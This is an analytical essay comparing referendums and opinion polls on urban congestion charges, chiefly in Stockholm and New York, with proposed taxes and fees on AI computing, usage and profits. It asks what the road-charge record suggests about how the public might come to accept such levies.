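# What congestion charge referendums suggest about public acceptance of AI usage levies

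## Congestion charges and AI levies: the terms of the comparison

A congestion charge is a fee for driving into or within a busy area at busy times, meant to reduce traffic. Singapore, London, Stockholm, Milan and New York all have one. Other cities have considered the idea and dropped it, often because the public disliked it, and a few have put it to a vote. Those votes, and the surveys researchers ran around them, are an unusually full record of how people judge a new charge for something that used to be free.

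Legislators, economists and a few AI executives have proposed levies on artificial intelligence: taxes on the computing power behind it, fees on each use of it, and claims on the profits or shares of the companies that sell it. Almost no one has lived with such a levy, so there is little direct evidence of how the public would respond. The record on road charges offers indirect evidence, but its usefulness depends on how similar the two kinds of charge are.

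### Why economists favour charging drivers

Every driver who joins a busy road slows down the others and pays nothing for doing so. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on other people without compensation and that its price leaves out. Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxes that would make people pay for such costs, and later economists worked out in the 1960s how to apply the idea to roads. One of them, William Vickrey, complained in 1963 that no other major field had pricing "so irrational, so out of date, and so conducive to waste" as urban transport. Carattini, Hall and colleagues (2024) quote him in *The New York congestion charge* and add that not much has changed since.

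Suppose 1,500 people travel into a city each morning. They can take a train, which always needs 30 minutes, or a road, which needs 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 50 cars on it. Everybody values time at €12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. Without a toll, people switch to the road until it is no faster than the train, which happens at 1,000 cars. One more car would then delay each of the others by 1.2 seconds. None of them would notice, but the total delay would be 20 minutes, worth €4, and the additional driver has no reason to consider it.

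Now the city charges €2, which is worth ten minutes to these travellers. They drive only if the road is at least ten minutes faster than the train, so the number of cars drops to 500 and the drive to 20 minutes. With N cars, total travel time is N(10 + N/50) + 30(1,500 − N) minutes. That is 45,000 minutes at 1,000 cars and 40,000 at 500, which is the minimum. The toll is right because one more car would delay the other 500 drivers by a total of ten minutes, which is worth €2.

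In the example, a driver who pays €2 and spends 20 minutes on the road is exactly as well off as when the trip was free and took 30. The people on the train still need 30 minutes. The 5,000 minutes saved are worth €1,000, and all of that goes to the city as 500 payments of €2. Travellers are better off only if the city spends the money on something they value. Real cities also get cleaner air and fewer accidents, which the example leaves out. Real drivers also differ. An electrician who bills €60 an hour will happily pay €2 to save ten minutes, while a cleaner with no train to switch to loses €2, less whatever the saved time is worth to her.

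Some people oppose a congestion charge without misunderstanding it. Carattini and colleagues put more weight on misunderstanding, and count limited information and biased beliefs among the reasons governments adopt so few ambitious environmental policies. Both explanations can be true of the same city, but they lead to different predictions. Experience can correct a mistaken belief about whether the charge will work, but it can't do much to win over people who know they lose money from it.

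### The usual form: Stockholm in 2006

Most cities with a congestion charge draw a boundary around the centre and charge vehicles for crossing it. Stockholm ran its charge as a trial from 3 January to 31 July 2006 and made it permanent in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) gives the tariff, converted at ten kronor to the euro. A crossing cost €2 in the peaks (7:30 to 8:30 and 16:00 to 17:30), €1.50 in the half hour on either side of each peak, and €1 at other times between 6:30 and 18:30. Drivers paid in both directions, so a return trip at peak times cost €4, and the most a vehicle could be charged in a day was €6. Evenings and weekends were free.

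The price varies by hour because the delay that one more car causes also varies. New York chose a simpler charge of $9, once a day, for a car that enters Manhattan south of 60th Street.

Under a congestion charge, the driver knows the price beforehand, pays it on every trip, and can avoid it by taking a train or leaving later. The driver also sits in the traffic that the charge is meant to reduce. This is true of most private motorists but not of everyone on the road. During the Stockholm trial, about 28% of crossings were exempt, including those by taxis. Later, new tax rules let people with company cars pay the charge out of gross salary, which cut its cost to them by at least 60%. Company cars made up 23% of the vehicles crossing.

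### Three kinds of AI levy

With a private car, the same person usually owes the congestion charge, pays it and bears the cost. Taxes on companies split these roles among different parties. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish the tax base (what the government taxes), the taxpayer (who is legally liable), the remitter (who sends in the money) and the incidence (who bears the cost after prices, wages and contracts adjust). With a sales tax, for example, the buyer is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter.

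A compute tax is a tax on the computing power used to train or run AI, or on the chips or electricity behind it. Virginia has a similar tax. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators of data centres, the warehouses of servers on which AI runs, owe tax on every kilowatt-hour they consume between July 2026 and June 2028. The electricity supplier lists the tax as a separate line on the operator's bill, which households do not see, and generally collects it and passes it to the state, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The tax covers any large facility that stores and processes digital data, including for film streaming and bank records, so it is only loosely an AI levy.

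A per-use fee is a charge on each query or on the tokens it uses, which is why people also call it a token tax. A token is a small piece of text or data that AI models read and write. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a policy institute, objects in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that nobody can say for certain what a token is, and that a tax with an unclear base is in trouble. On the other side, an opinion article in The American Prospect argues that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. That seems a fair reply for billing within one company, but it is weaker across companies, since two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

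Proposals for per-use fees on AI differ in whose use they cover. The campaign of Tom Steyer, then running for governor of California, told Bloomberg that his token tax would apply to large corporate users and leave consumers alone. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose nearly the reverse. They would tax consumer chatbots and exempt the AI that firms use in manufacturing or research, because a tax on business inputs piles up at each stage of production. Both designs are called token taxes, but members of the public would pay the consumer tax directly when they used a chatbot and would notice the corporate tax, if at all, as slightly higher prices for goods.

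A windfall levy is a claim on the exceptional profits or the shares of AI companies. The traditional kind taxes profits above some ordinary level. A levy on shares can reach companies that have soared in value but aren't yet profitable. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* describes a levy of this kind that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, under which companies voluntarily promise to share their gains if AI makes them enormously rich.

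| Charge | What the government charges for | Who sends in the money | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | Driving in a busy area at busy times | The driver or the vehicle's owner | Mostly the same person |
| Compute tax | Computing power, chips or electricity | The data centre operator or its electricity supplier | The operator, AI developers, and their customers through higher prices |
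| Per-use fee | Queries or tokens | The company that sells the AI service | Individual users, or businesses and then their customers |
| Windfall levy | Exceptional profits, or shares | The AI company | Mainly its shareholders |

The last column depends on pass-through, the share of a tax on a company that its customers pay through higher prices. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and the government taxes the seller $2 per subscriber. If the price rises to $21.50, pass-through is 75%. Pass-through depends on how readily customers would leave and how much competition the seller faces. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, told Bloomberg that consumers would ultimately pay a new excise tax on AI.

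A tax on profits, by contrast, gives the company no reason to raise its price. If it earns the most by charging $20, it will still earn the most at $20 after the government takes a third of the profit. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, therefore expect that a tax on a true windfall would not discourage the use of AI. Korinek and Lockwood agree with the principle but concede that exceptional returns are difficult to tell from ordinary ones in practice, and a levy that cut into ordinary returns could reduce investment and so raise prices later.

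As of December 2026, most of these AI levies were not in force. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a list from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, separates the taxes that American policymakers have proposed or enacted from those they could still adopt. Virginia's electricity tax is one of the few in force, while Congress has not passed the bills for the token tax and the levy on shares.

### What the charge is for

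Passing a tax on to customers is a defect in a levy meant to make companies pay, but a congestion charge works only if drivers bear it. If a city billed car manufacturers instead and drivers noticed no difference, none would switch to the train. Faivre and Cen argue similarly that corrective taxes on AI often reduce harm by raising prices for customers.

Most supporters of AI levies seem to want revenue rather than reduced use. Gordon and Patel describe their aim as raising money for workers whom AI displaces, and point out that this conflicts with slowing AI down, because a tax that sharply reduces use also collects less. Stockholm faced a mild form of the same conflict, since drivers who switch to the train pay no toll. But the city's priority was clear, and it could call the charge a success if traffic fell. For a token tax meant to raise revenue, it is less obvious what would count as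 success apart from the amount collected.

AI levies also differ from congestion charges in who pays and who benefits. Drivers delay one another, so the people who pay a congestion charge are largely the people whom congestion hurts, and those who keep driving get faster journeys in return. The externalities that Faivre and Cen list for AI, including job losses and higher electricity and water prices near data centres, mostly fall on people who would not owe the tax. A household near a data centre might well gain from a compute tax if the tax slowed demand for power or paid for grid upgrades, but it might never connect a lower bill with the tax. A person paying a fee on each chatbot query would see the cost, while the benefit would go to other people.

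### Acceptability, acceptance and votes

Acceptability is how people judge a charge before it exists, and acceptance is how they judge it once they live with it. Researchers often use the first word for both, as Börjesson and colleagues do, but the distinction matters because the two can differ a lot. In Stockholm, 36% of citizens said just before the trial that they would probably or most likely vote for permanent charges, and 52% said so once the trial had started.

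Before a congestion charge starts, people have to guess, perhaps badly, how it will affect traffic, their own spending and the city. Afterwards they can judge it partly from experience, but they may also have resigned themselves to something they can't change. Two polls taken a year apart don't show which of these explains a change in opinion, or whether the charge caused the change at all. To get closer to an answer, Carattini and colleagues planned in their New York study to question the same people before the launch and about six months after it. They also planned to put the same questions to residents of Boston, Chicago, Philadelphia and Washington, which had no charge, and of London and Singapore, which had long had one.

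A referendum records how eligible people who voted answered one question on one day. It can take place before a charge exists or after people have tried it, so it may reflect acceptability in one city and acceptance in another. Stockholm's referendum followed the trial. A majority in the city voted to keep the charges, but the combined count across the county, where only some municipalities voted, went against them. Public support also does not determine what politicians do. Börjesson and colleagues treat political support as a separate matter, which in Stockholm also required an agreement over power and money.

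Nearly all the available opinion on AI levies concerns acceptability, meaning people's attitudes before they have experienced a levy. Virginia has taxed data centres since July 2026, but most Virginians have no reason to notice the tax, so it is hard to see how they could come to accept it through experience, as Stockholm's residents did with the congestion charge.

Findings about road charges apply to an AI levy only if they rest on features the two share. If drivers came to accept a charge because they paid it for months and found it bearable, the finding could apply to a fee on a consumer's chatbot bill but would have little bearing on a tax on servers. If they accepted it because the streets were visibly emptier, an AI levy would need a benefit that people could see and attribute to it. Findings about where the money goes, or what a charge is called, seem less specific to roads. Road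 charges usually began unpopular and gained support in use, whereas Ramzanali reports majorities in American polls for new taxes on AI. Such polls generally leave out what respondents might pay, so experience of an actual levy could lower support as easily as raise it.

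## The votes on road charges: what was asked, of whom and when

Between 2005 and 2014, voters in Edinburgh, Stockholm, Greater Manchester, Milan and Gothenburg voted on congestion charges. In Edinburgh and Greater Manchester the charge was only a proposal, so the vote measured acceptability. Drivers in the other three cities had already been paying a charge for months or years, so those votes came closer to measuring acceptance.

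| Vote | Who could vote | Charge before the vote | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, 2005 | City voters | None | About a quarter in favour | The plan died |
| Stockholm, September 2006 | City voters (14 other municipalities held their own votes) | Yes, January to July 2006 | 53% in favour, leaving out blank ballots; turnout about 75% | A new government brought the charge back in August 2007 |
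| Greater Manchester, December 2008 | Voters in all ten boroughs | None | 21% in favour; turnout 53% | The plan died |
| Milan, 2011 | City voters | Yes, since 2008 | Majority in favour | Charging continued |
| Gothenburg, 2014 | City voters | Yes, since January 2013 | Majority against | The charge stayed |

Except for Gothenburg in the last row, the votes in the table suggest that people reject a charge they haven't tried and approve one they have. In Gothenburg, a majority voted no after drivers had paid the charge for at least a year.

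### Edinburgh and Manchester: voting on a plan

The Edinburgh proposal "failed miserably" (Hårsman and Quigley, 2010, *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*), with only about a quarter of voters in favour.

Greater Manchester's plan was more complicated. A driver heading inwards in the morning peak would have paid £2 to cross the M60, the motorway that rings the city, and another £1 to enter the centre. Leaving in the evening peak would have cost £1 at each boundary, bringing the daily round trip to £5. The charge was half of a package that also included new tram lines and buses, and it would not have started until 2013. Voters in December 2008 therefore had to imagine the charge and its effect on traffic almost five years ahead.

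Voters in all ten Greater Manchester boroughs rejected the plan. The yes vote ranged from 16% in Salford to 28% in the city of Manchester. About 219,000 people voted yes, roughly one in nine of those entitled to vote, and more than 800,000 voted no. The rules required a majority in most of the boroughs, but the plan would also have failed on a simple majority of all votes, or if only some of the boroughs had voted.

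### Stockholm: voting after a trial

Stockholm voted after its trial because supporters of the charge wanted that order. Two opposition parties, the Moderates and the Liberals, had called for a referendum, and a motorists' association submitted 32,047 signatures in support. In April 2003 the council agreed to a referendum, but only after a full-scale trial. The opposition continued to object. The city administration printed their complaint alongside its proposal for the ballot (Stockholms stad, 2006). They said that 78% of Stockholmers had voted for parties that rejected the charge, and that the city was now starting it without asking them.

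The two sides also disagreed over the ballot paper. Two sentences before the question explained that the charge was meant to shorten queues and improve the environment, and that the revenue would return to the Stockholm region for public transport and roads. The question, in English, was "Do you think environmental charges/congestion tax should be used in Stockholm?" The Moderates and Liberals wanted the same question without the explanation, and likened the majority's version to a campaign leaflet. They had a point, but the result doesn't show how many votes the explanation changed.

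Published figures for the yes vote range from 51% to 53%, and most of the difference comes from blank ballots. Voters could choose a ballot paper marked yes, no or blank. In the minutes of Stockholms kommunfullmäktige (2006), the city council, the outgoing mayor, Annika Billström, gave the result as 51.3% yes and 45.5% no. The remaining 3.2% of ballots were neither, and excluding them raises the yes share to 53.0%. Åsa Romson of the Green Party gave that figure at the same meeting, and Börjesson and colleagues also use it.

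Two other versions of the result are in circulation. Three days after the vote, *Stockholm Adopts Congestion Charge* (Naparstek, 2006) reported a near-complete count of 51.7% yes and 45.6% no, which also comes to 53% yes when blank ballots are excluded. Hårsman and Quigley write 52 to 48, which seems to round the yes share of all ballots and count everything else as no. Yes won in every version, with more than half of the ballots even when blanks are included.

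Hårsman and Quigley report that 490,867 of 620,912 eligible people, or 79%, took part in the referendum. They almost certainly used the count for the municipal election by mistake, since that election, held the same day, drew 490,869 votes. Romson put turnout in the referendum at 75%. The yes, no and blank votes add up to about 474,000, or 76% of eligible voters. On either count, roughly 39% of eligible voters said yes to the charge and 35% said no.

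The result was legally only advisory, but every party on the council had promised to follow it. Keeping that promise fell to opponents of the charge, because the Alliance, four centre-right parties that had campaigned against it, won 53.8% of the municipal vote on the same day. The Alliance also took over the national government. James Savage, who edited an English-language Swedish newspaper, told Streetsblog that the outcome was "rather contradictory" because voters kept the charge and threw out the party that had introduced it. Both majorities came from the same electoral roll, so some people must have voted for both the Alliance and the charge. Two weeks later the incoming government announced that it would bring the charge back and spend the revenue on roads.

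### Milan and Gothenburg

Milan had charged drivers since 2008, and its voters backed charging in 2011. The scheme stopped once afterwards, when a legal dispute suspended it for eight weeks in 2012 (Frondel, Helmers and Sommer, 2025, *Fostering the Acceptance of Congestion Charges*).

Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, started charging on 1 January 2013 without a trial period, and the referendum followed in 2014. Voters rejected the charge, but politicians kept it because they had tied it to national transport grants. Frondel and colleagues write that all parties supported the introduction of the charge despite a negative referendum, which wrongly suggests that the vote came before the charge.

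Any of several differences could explain why Gothenburg voted differently from Stockholm, and a single vote isn't enough to separate them. Hysing and Isaksson, cited by Frondel and colleagues, suggest that Stockholm's scheme was easier to understand and that its politicians explained the goals more clearly. Gothenburg also had much less congestion before the charge, so drivers there had less to gain from paying it. Stockholm's charge had ended on 31 July, and traffic had climbed most of the way back by the September vote, so people could compare the streets with and without it, whereas Gothenburg's charge was still running when the city voted.

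### What five votes can establish

Two of the five referendums, in Stockholm and Milan, went in favour of a charge. Voters in both cities had experience of one, as did voters in Gothenburg, who voted against. If experience made no difference to how people vote, both wins would still fall in cities with experience 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs of cities come from these three. Without Gothenburg, every city with experience would have voted in favour and every city without it against, but with only four cities that would still happen by chance one time in six.

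Besides experience, the cities also differed in the prices they charged, the areas they covered, the questions they asked and the electorates that voted. Opposition may well have been weaker to start with in cities where the government could impose a charge without asking voters first. Stockholm is a partial exception, because the trial there owed little to public enthusiasm. The Green Party demanded it in 2002 in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and Stockholm's own Social Democrats had promised before the election not to introduce it.

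The yes vote was 21% in Manchester and about 25% in Edinburgh but 53% in Stockholm, a gap of around 30 points. In Stockholm, the share who told pollsters they would probably vote yes rose by only 16 points once the trial began. If the city had voted in December 2005, the charge would probably have lost, but by less than it did in Edinburgh. Part of the gap, perhaps half, therefore seems to come from differences between the cities rather than from experience of the charge.

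The five votes are more useful for refuting general claims, however, because one counterexample is enough. Stockholm and Milan show that a congestion charge can win a popular vote, and Gothenburg shows that living with one for a year doesn't always win people over. It is much harder to show that voters will always reject a charge in advance, since only two of these cities asked them beforehand.

### Who had a vote

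Only residents of the City of Stockholm could decide whether to keep the charge, although many of the people who would pay it lived elsewhere. In a passage published by Stockholms stad, the opposition parties objected that tens of thousands of people commuted into the city every day from other parts of the county and would be affected as much as the city's own residents. The Liberals proposed a county-wide referendum, but the county council rejected the idea, according to another Stockholms stad paper. Fourteen neighbouring municipalities then held their own votes, also on 17 September 2006. The question on their ballots was simply whether a congestion tax should become permanent in Stockholm, with no mention of queues, the environment or the use of the money.

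All fourteen voted no. The yes vote ranged from 29.6% in Lidingö, an island suburb, to 45.9% in Vaxholm.

| Electorate | Yes and no votes | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| City of Stockholm | 458,786 | 53.0% |
| Fourteen neighbouring municipalities | 324,786 | 39.8% |
| All fifteen together | 783,572 | 47.5% |

The charge won a majority in the city but lost when the votes of neighbouring municipalities were added. Neither count is clearly the right one. The city vote left out people who paid the charge, and the combined vote is biased because about half of the neighbouring municipalities held no referendum. Hårsman and Quigley note that only municipalities whose leaders opposed the trial held one. Börjesson and colleagues conclude that the combined count makes the county look more hostile to the charge than it was.

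A county-wide vote could have gone either way. In the combined count, yes was about 39,000 votes behind. The Stockholm region had some 1.89 million inhabitants, of whom 771,000 lived in the city. If turnout everywhere had matched the city's, the municipalities that held no referendum would have added roughly 340,000 votes, and about 56% of those would have had to be yes to close the gap. That is a higher share than in the city itself, which suggests that the whole county might have voted no. But a regional poll late in the trial found 54% in favour of the experiment.

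Savage said the suburbs opposed the charge because they were the ones who had to pay it, while most people in the city either had no car or didn't drive it to work every day. The division was less clear than that, since fewer than 300,000 of the city's residents lived inside the charging boundary and the rest had to cross it to reach the centre. But many city voters would still get emptier streets while paying little or nothing.

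The mismatch between who votes and who pays is greater for AI levies than for road charges. Virginians elect Virginia's legislators, but many people who use the state's data centres live elsewhere and can't vote there, though they may end up paying part of its electricity tax. If most people who back AI taxes in polls expect somebody else to pay, their support resembles that of Stockholmers who never drove into the centre.

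### Self-interest and party in Stockholm's districts

Opinion also varied within the city. Of its 461 voting precincts, 321 voted for the charge, 139 voted against and one was tied. The yes vote was below 40% in 26 precincts and above 60% in 42. Hårsman and Quigley used these differences to study how far people voted according to the charge's effect on their own commute, and how far they followed their party.

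Hårsman and Quigley started from a traffic model that divided the city into zones, 339 of which had residents. For each zone, the model predicted how many minutes the average commuter would save per trip because of the charge, and how many more kronor the trip would cost. Estimates from this model were public before the referendum. They then distributed the precinct votes over the zones and ran a regression, which estimates how the yes vote changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Besides the time saved and the added cost, the factors included the share of votes for the Alliance, education, age, sex and country of birth.

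People in a zone might have opposed the charge because they followed the Alliance, but they might also have voted for the Alliance because they opposed the charge. Hårsman and Quigley therefore predicted each zone's Alliance vote from its results in the 2003 national referendum on joining the euro, which they chose as a measure of general politics unrelated to road charges. The estimates hardly changed, which makes it less likely that anger about the charge was driving the Alliance vote. It doesn't rule this out, because a euro vote is only a rough guide to a zone's politics.

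These are the main results, as differences between otherwise similar zones:

| Difference between zones | Change in the yes vote |
|---|---|
| One minute more saved per trip (8.3 hours a year) | About 7 points higher |
| One krona more in cost per trip (500 kronor a year) | About 1.7 points lower |
| Alliance vote 10 points higher | About 4.6 points lower |
| Inside the charging boundary | About 2 points higher |

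Zones with many public transport users were no more supportive of the charge than others, after accounting for time and cost. Hårsman and Quigley take this as a sign that people were weighing what they stood to gain and lose, rather than simply voting as drivers or passengers.

Self-interest probably moved fewer votes than the seven points per minute suggest. About 73% of work trips were by public transport before the charge and gained almost nothing in speed, so the average saving over all trips was under a minute in almost every zone. The difference in time saved between the zones that gained most and least therefore accounted for a few points of the vote on the charge. Two zones whose Alliance vote differed by 20 points would differ by about nine points on the charge. Residents' background seems to have mattered even more. Time, cost and party together accounted for 28% of the variation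 between zones, and adding education, age, sex and country of birth raised this to 80%.

We can check the estimates by the value of time they imply. If a minute is worth seven points and a krona 1.7, a minute is worth about four kronor, or roughly 250 kronor an hour. Swedish planners at the time valued an hour of private travel at 51 to 65 kronor. Hårsman and Quigley arrive at 53 to 69 kronor, but only after adjusting for the small share of commuters who drive, and it isn't clear why that adjustment should lower the figure. Perhaps the minutes in their regression also reflect other benefits, such as quieter streets where traffic fell most.

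The analysis has two further limits. First, it compares zones, so it can't show how any particular group voted. Support was lower in zones with more foreign-born residents, for example, but the no votes there may have come from Swedish-born residents. Second, Hårsman and Quigley conclude that people who have experienced a charge are prepared to adopt it, but every Stockholm voter had been through the trial, so they had no voters without that experience for comparison. Their data do show that, after a trial, support was higher in the zones that gained more from the charge.

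### Bergen: shorter queues and no change of mind

Bergen, on Norway's west coast, is a useful contrast to Stockholm because researchers there measured both traffic and residents' opinions before and after a change in price. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* reports the results. The city put toll booths around its centre in 1986 to pay for roads, and for thirty years the toll was the same at all hours. On 1 February 2016 the toll for a car rose from 25 to 45 kroner in the rush hour and fell to 19 kroner at other times.

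The new prices cut the total time drivers in the city spent in queues by over 7,000 hours a day. The researchers commissioned five telephone surveys of 600 to 639 residents each, two before the change and three after it, the last in February 2018, about two years after the change. Respondents rated the new system from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The average was 3.85 before and 3.78 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

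Changes in support differed between boroughs, which the averages don't show. Support rose most in the northern suburbs, where delays fell the most, and fell in the west, where drivers gained least. This fits what Hårsman and Quigley found in Stockholm, and extends it to changes in opinion, not just levels. But the evidence is thin, because the comparison with traffic delays has only four points, one for each part of the city, and the fall in the west was of borderline statistical significance. The one borough with a clearly significant change, Arna in the east, had just 101 respondents and no direct road to the centre on which to measure delays.

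The Bergen researchers suspect that opinion had settled long before 2016. When the toll ring opened thirty years earlier, a newspaper poll found 54% against and 13% in favour. Within a year 50% were in favour and 36.5% against, a shift much like the one later seen in Stockholm. By 2016 residents had argued about tolls for decades, and most had presumably taken a side. The new tariff was a variation on a familiar charge, so they had little left to learn from experiencing it. If this is right, a trial is most useful when the charge is new and people have not yet made up their minds.

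Arguments over the tolls continued. A protest movement called "Nok er nok!" ("Enough is enough!") demonstrated in the streets against them, and in 2018 it announced plans to run its own candidates for the city council.

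## Trial periods and the course of opinion

A trial period is a fixed term in which a charge operates before anyone decides whether to keep it. In Stockholm's trial, drivers paid the charge for a set number of months, and the city measured and published the effects. The charge then stopped, and people voted afterwards. London and New York also charged drivers and measured the effects, but they set no end date, did not stop the charge and held no vote afterwards.

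Paying the charge during a trial shows drivers what it costs them, which they may have guessed badly. Published figures give everyone the same facts about traffic to argue over. Switching the charge off at the end of the trial allows a second comparison. If traffic falls when a charge begins, a rise in fuel prices might be the cause, but that explanation is much less plausible if traffic rises again when the charge ends. A fixed term also changes what opponents are agreeing to, because they know the charge will end unless people choose to bring it back.

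By this standard Virginia's two-year tax on the electricity of data centres is hardly a trial for the public, since households never see it.

### Stockholm before, during and after

According to Eliasson's *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014), the Green Party had asked for a full-scale trial lasting several years. Stockholm's trial lasted just under seven months, from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Traffic across the boundary dropped immediately and settled about 22% below its 2005 level, which cut congestion by 30 to 50%. Hårsman and Quigley write that the city published detailed results well before the referendum. They also mention that Stockholm temporarily expanded public transport alongside the charge, so voters were judging the two together.

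Six surveys between 2004 and 2011 asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. Eliasson measures support as the share who answered "certainly yes" or "probably yes", excluding those who didn't know.

| Survey | Stage | Support, leaving out "don't know" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Decision taken, no charge yet | 43% | 11% |
| Autumn 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% | 10% |
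| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% | 8% |
| December 2007 | Charge back for about four months | 65% | 19% |
| 2010 | Permanent charge | 67% | 20% |
| 2011 | Permanent charge | 68% | 15% |

Support fell by 9 points as the trial approached and rose by 19 within four months of its start. The share of newspaper articles on the subject that were negative fell from 39% before the trial to 22% afterwards, and the positive share rose from 3% to 42%.

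The first three surveys sampled the whole county, the next two only the city, and the last one the built-up core of the county. Eliasson found support about three points higher in the city than in the county, which is too small a difference to explain the pattern but enough to raise the later figures slightly.

The 12-point rise in support between April 2006 and December 2007 excludes undecided respondents, and it came mostly from fading opposition, much less from new supporters. Among all respondents, the share who would have voted yes rose only from 48% to 52%, and most of that gain could come from the switch to a city sample. Meanwhile, the no share fell from 43% to 28%, and "don't know" more than doubled. The share who were certain they would vote no fell from 35% to 16%, and the share certain they would vote yes also shrank a little. This is still a change in acceptance, but indifference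 might not survive a large price rise as well as real support would.

The traffic that returned after Stockholm switched off its charge doesn't seem to have won over many new supporters, though it may have kept some people from going back to opposing it. A common account gives the switch-off much of the credit for the yes vote seven weeks later, on the grounds that the returning traffic had reminded people what they stood to lose. That is plausible, but the figures show little sign of it. Support stood at 53% across the county in April, and 53% of valid votes in the city were yes in September. Since the city was usually a few points more favourable than the county, support there may even have slipped.

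People also recalled their own changes of opinion poorly. In the 2006 survey, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When a new sample was asked the same question about 2006 a year later, only 13% said so, although the yes vote had grown by 19 points. A city that wants to know whether a trial changed opinion therefore has to poll before the trial starts, because asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds will miss much of the change.

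### The claimed general course, and London

In 2006 the transport researcher Phil Goodwin described how opinion on congestion charging typically changes, in an account that Eliasson reproduces. The general idea gets decent support at first, but support falls when "the devil of the detail emerges", because people can work out who will pay and how much. Once the charge starts and roughly delivers what its promoters promised, support builds again, perhaps over many years. Stockholm's figures follow this course closely.

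London began charging in February 2003, with neither a trial period nor a referendum. Support in polls rose from roughly 40% before the start to a little over half afterwards, and Eliasson lists London and Norway's toll cities among the places where attitudes improved once charging began. London fits Goodwin's curve but is a weak test of it, because he drew on London's experience when he proposed it. New York is a better test because it started charging 19 years after his article.

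### New York, 2024 to 2026

New York fits the falling half of the curve well. In January 2019, when the state legislature was about to take up the plan, 52% of state residents supported it in a Siena College poll (Streetsblog NYC, *Poll*, 2019). Five years later the toll had a price and a start date, but Governor Kathy Hochul paused it indefinitely in June 2024, shortly before it was due to begin. Voters backed the pause by 45% to 23% (Brachfeld, *Congestion pricing*, 2024). By August, 59% wanted her to stop the toll for good (Streetsblog NYC, *Wednesday's Headlines*, 2024).

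*How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) recounts that Hochul revived the toll at a lower price days after the November 2024 presidential election. In early December, the *Siena College New York State Poll* (Siena College Research Institute, 2024) found that 51% of voters opposed the new plan and 29% supported it. Charging began on 5 January 2025.

| Siena poll | Question | New York City, for and against | Whole state, for and against |
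|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Support or oppose the $9 toll | 32–56 | 29–51 |
| March 2025 | Should it remain or be eliminated | 42–35 | 33–40 |
| May 2025 | Same as March | 48–38 | 39–41 |
| June 2025 | Same as March | 45–35 | 37–44 |

If we count only people who took a side, as Eliasson does for Stockholm, support in the city rose from 36% in December to 55% in March and 56% in May and June. In Stockholm, it rose from 34% to 53%. The two increases are very similar, though part of the similarity is probably an accident of wording.

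In December, Siena asked voters whether they supported or opposed the toll. From March, interviewers first read out that Governor Hochul said the toll was working and should remain, and that President Trump called it an unfair tax on working commuters that should be eliminated, then asked whether it should remain. The new question was about an existing toll instead of a planned one, and it linked each answer to a politician, one of whom is very unpopular in the city. Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll Support for Congestion Pricing Keeps Rising* (2025) reported a 15-point swing statewide by adding the rise in "support" to the fall in opposition between December and March, although the two polls had asked different questions. A poll in early February for the Partnership for New York City (2025), a business group that backs the toll, kept the word "support" and found 37% of city voters in favour,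 five points above Siena's December figure. Siena's own figure had risen ten points by March. Perhaps half of that rise was real at that stage, though the comparison is rough because the two polls differ in other ways.

The three polls from March onwards are comparable, and support did not rise steadily across them. In the city, "remain" led by seven points, then ten, then ten. Statewide, it trailed by seven, then two, then seven. Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) has a margin of error of 4.4 points for June, so the statewide drop from May could easily be due to chance.

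If the slip was real, it came from outside the city. Between the May and June editions of Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College Poll* (2025), opponents' lead over supporters of the toll grew from 12 points to 29 in the suburbs and from 8 to 12 upstate, while supporters' lead in the city didn't change. Suburban voters made up about a quarter of the sample, some 200 people, so their figures vary more from poll to poll than the others. Still, the division resembles Stockholm's, where the city voted yes and the suburbs no. Siena polls only New York State, which, as NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls city voters approve* (2025) points out, leaves out the many commuters who drive in from New Jersey.

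Later events reveal more about the politics of the toll than about public opinion. By its first anniversary in January 2026, which Hochul marked with a celebration, the uproar had "largely faded", according to WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later*. Voters re-elected her in November 2026 with the toll in force, which Colon (2026), in *Election Recap*, counts as a win for transit. But Streetsblog, where he writes, campaigns for such policies, and people vote for a governor for many other reasons. The result does show that a politician can start an unpopular charge and keep her job, although Stockholm's Social Democrats lost office.

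Goodwin's curve fits opinion in New York City, but only weakly in the state as a whole, where none of these polls from 2024 onwards found a majority for the toll. Six months may be too short to judge, since opposition in Stockholm kept shrinking for more than a year after the trial.

### Evidence with something to compare

Comparing a city that has a charge with similar cities that don't can separate the effect of the charge from that of other events at the time. Hamilton and Eliasson surveyed residents of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon, and Eliasson summarises the results. Residents of the three cities had similar views on the environment and were alike in most other respects that affect views on charging. Opinion in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, resembled opinion in Stockholm before its trial, but Stockholm had since become far more favourable. The only difference that could explain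 this was experience of the charge. However, the researchers surveyed Helsinki and Lyon only once, so they couldn't check that opinion in the three cities would otherwise have moved together.

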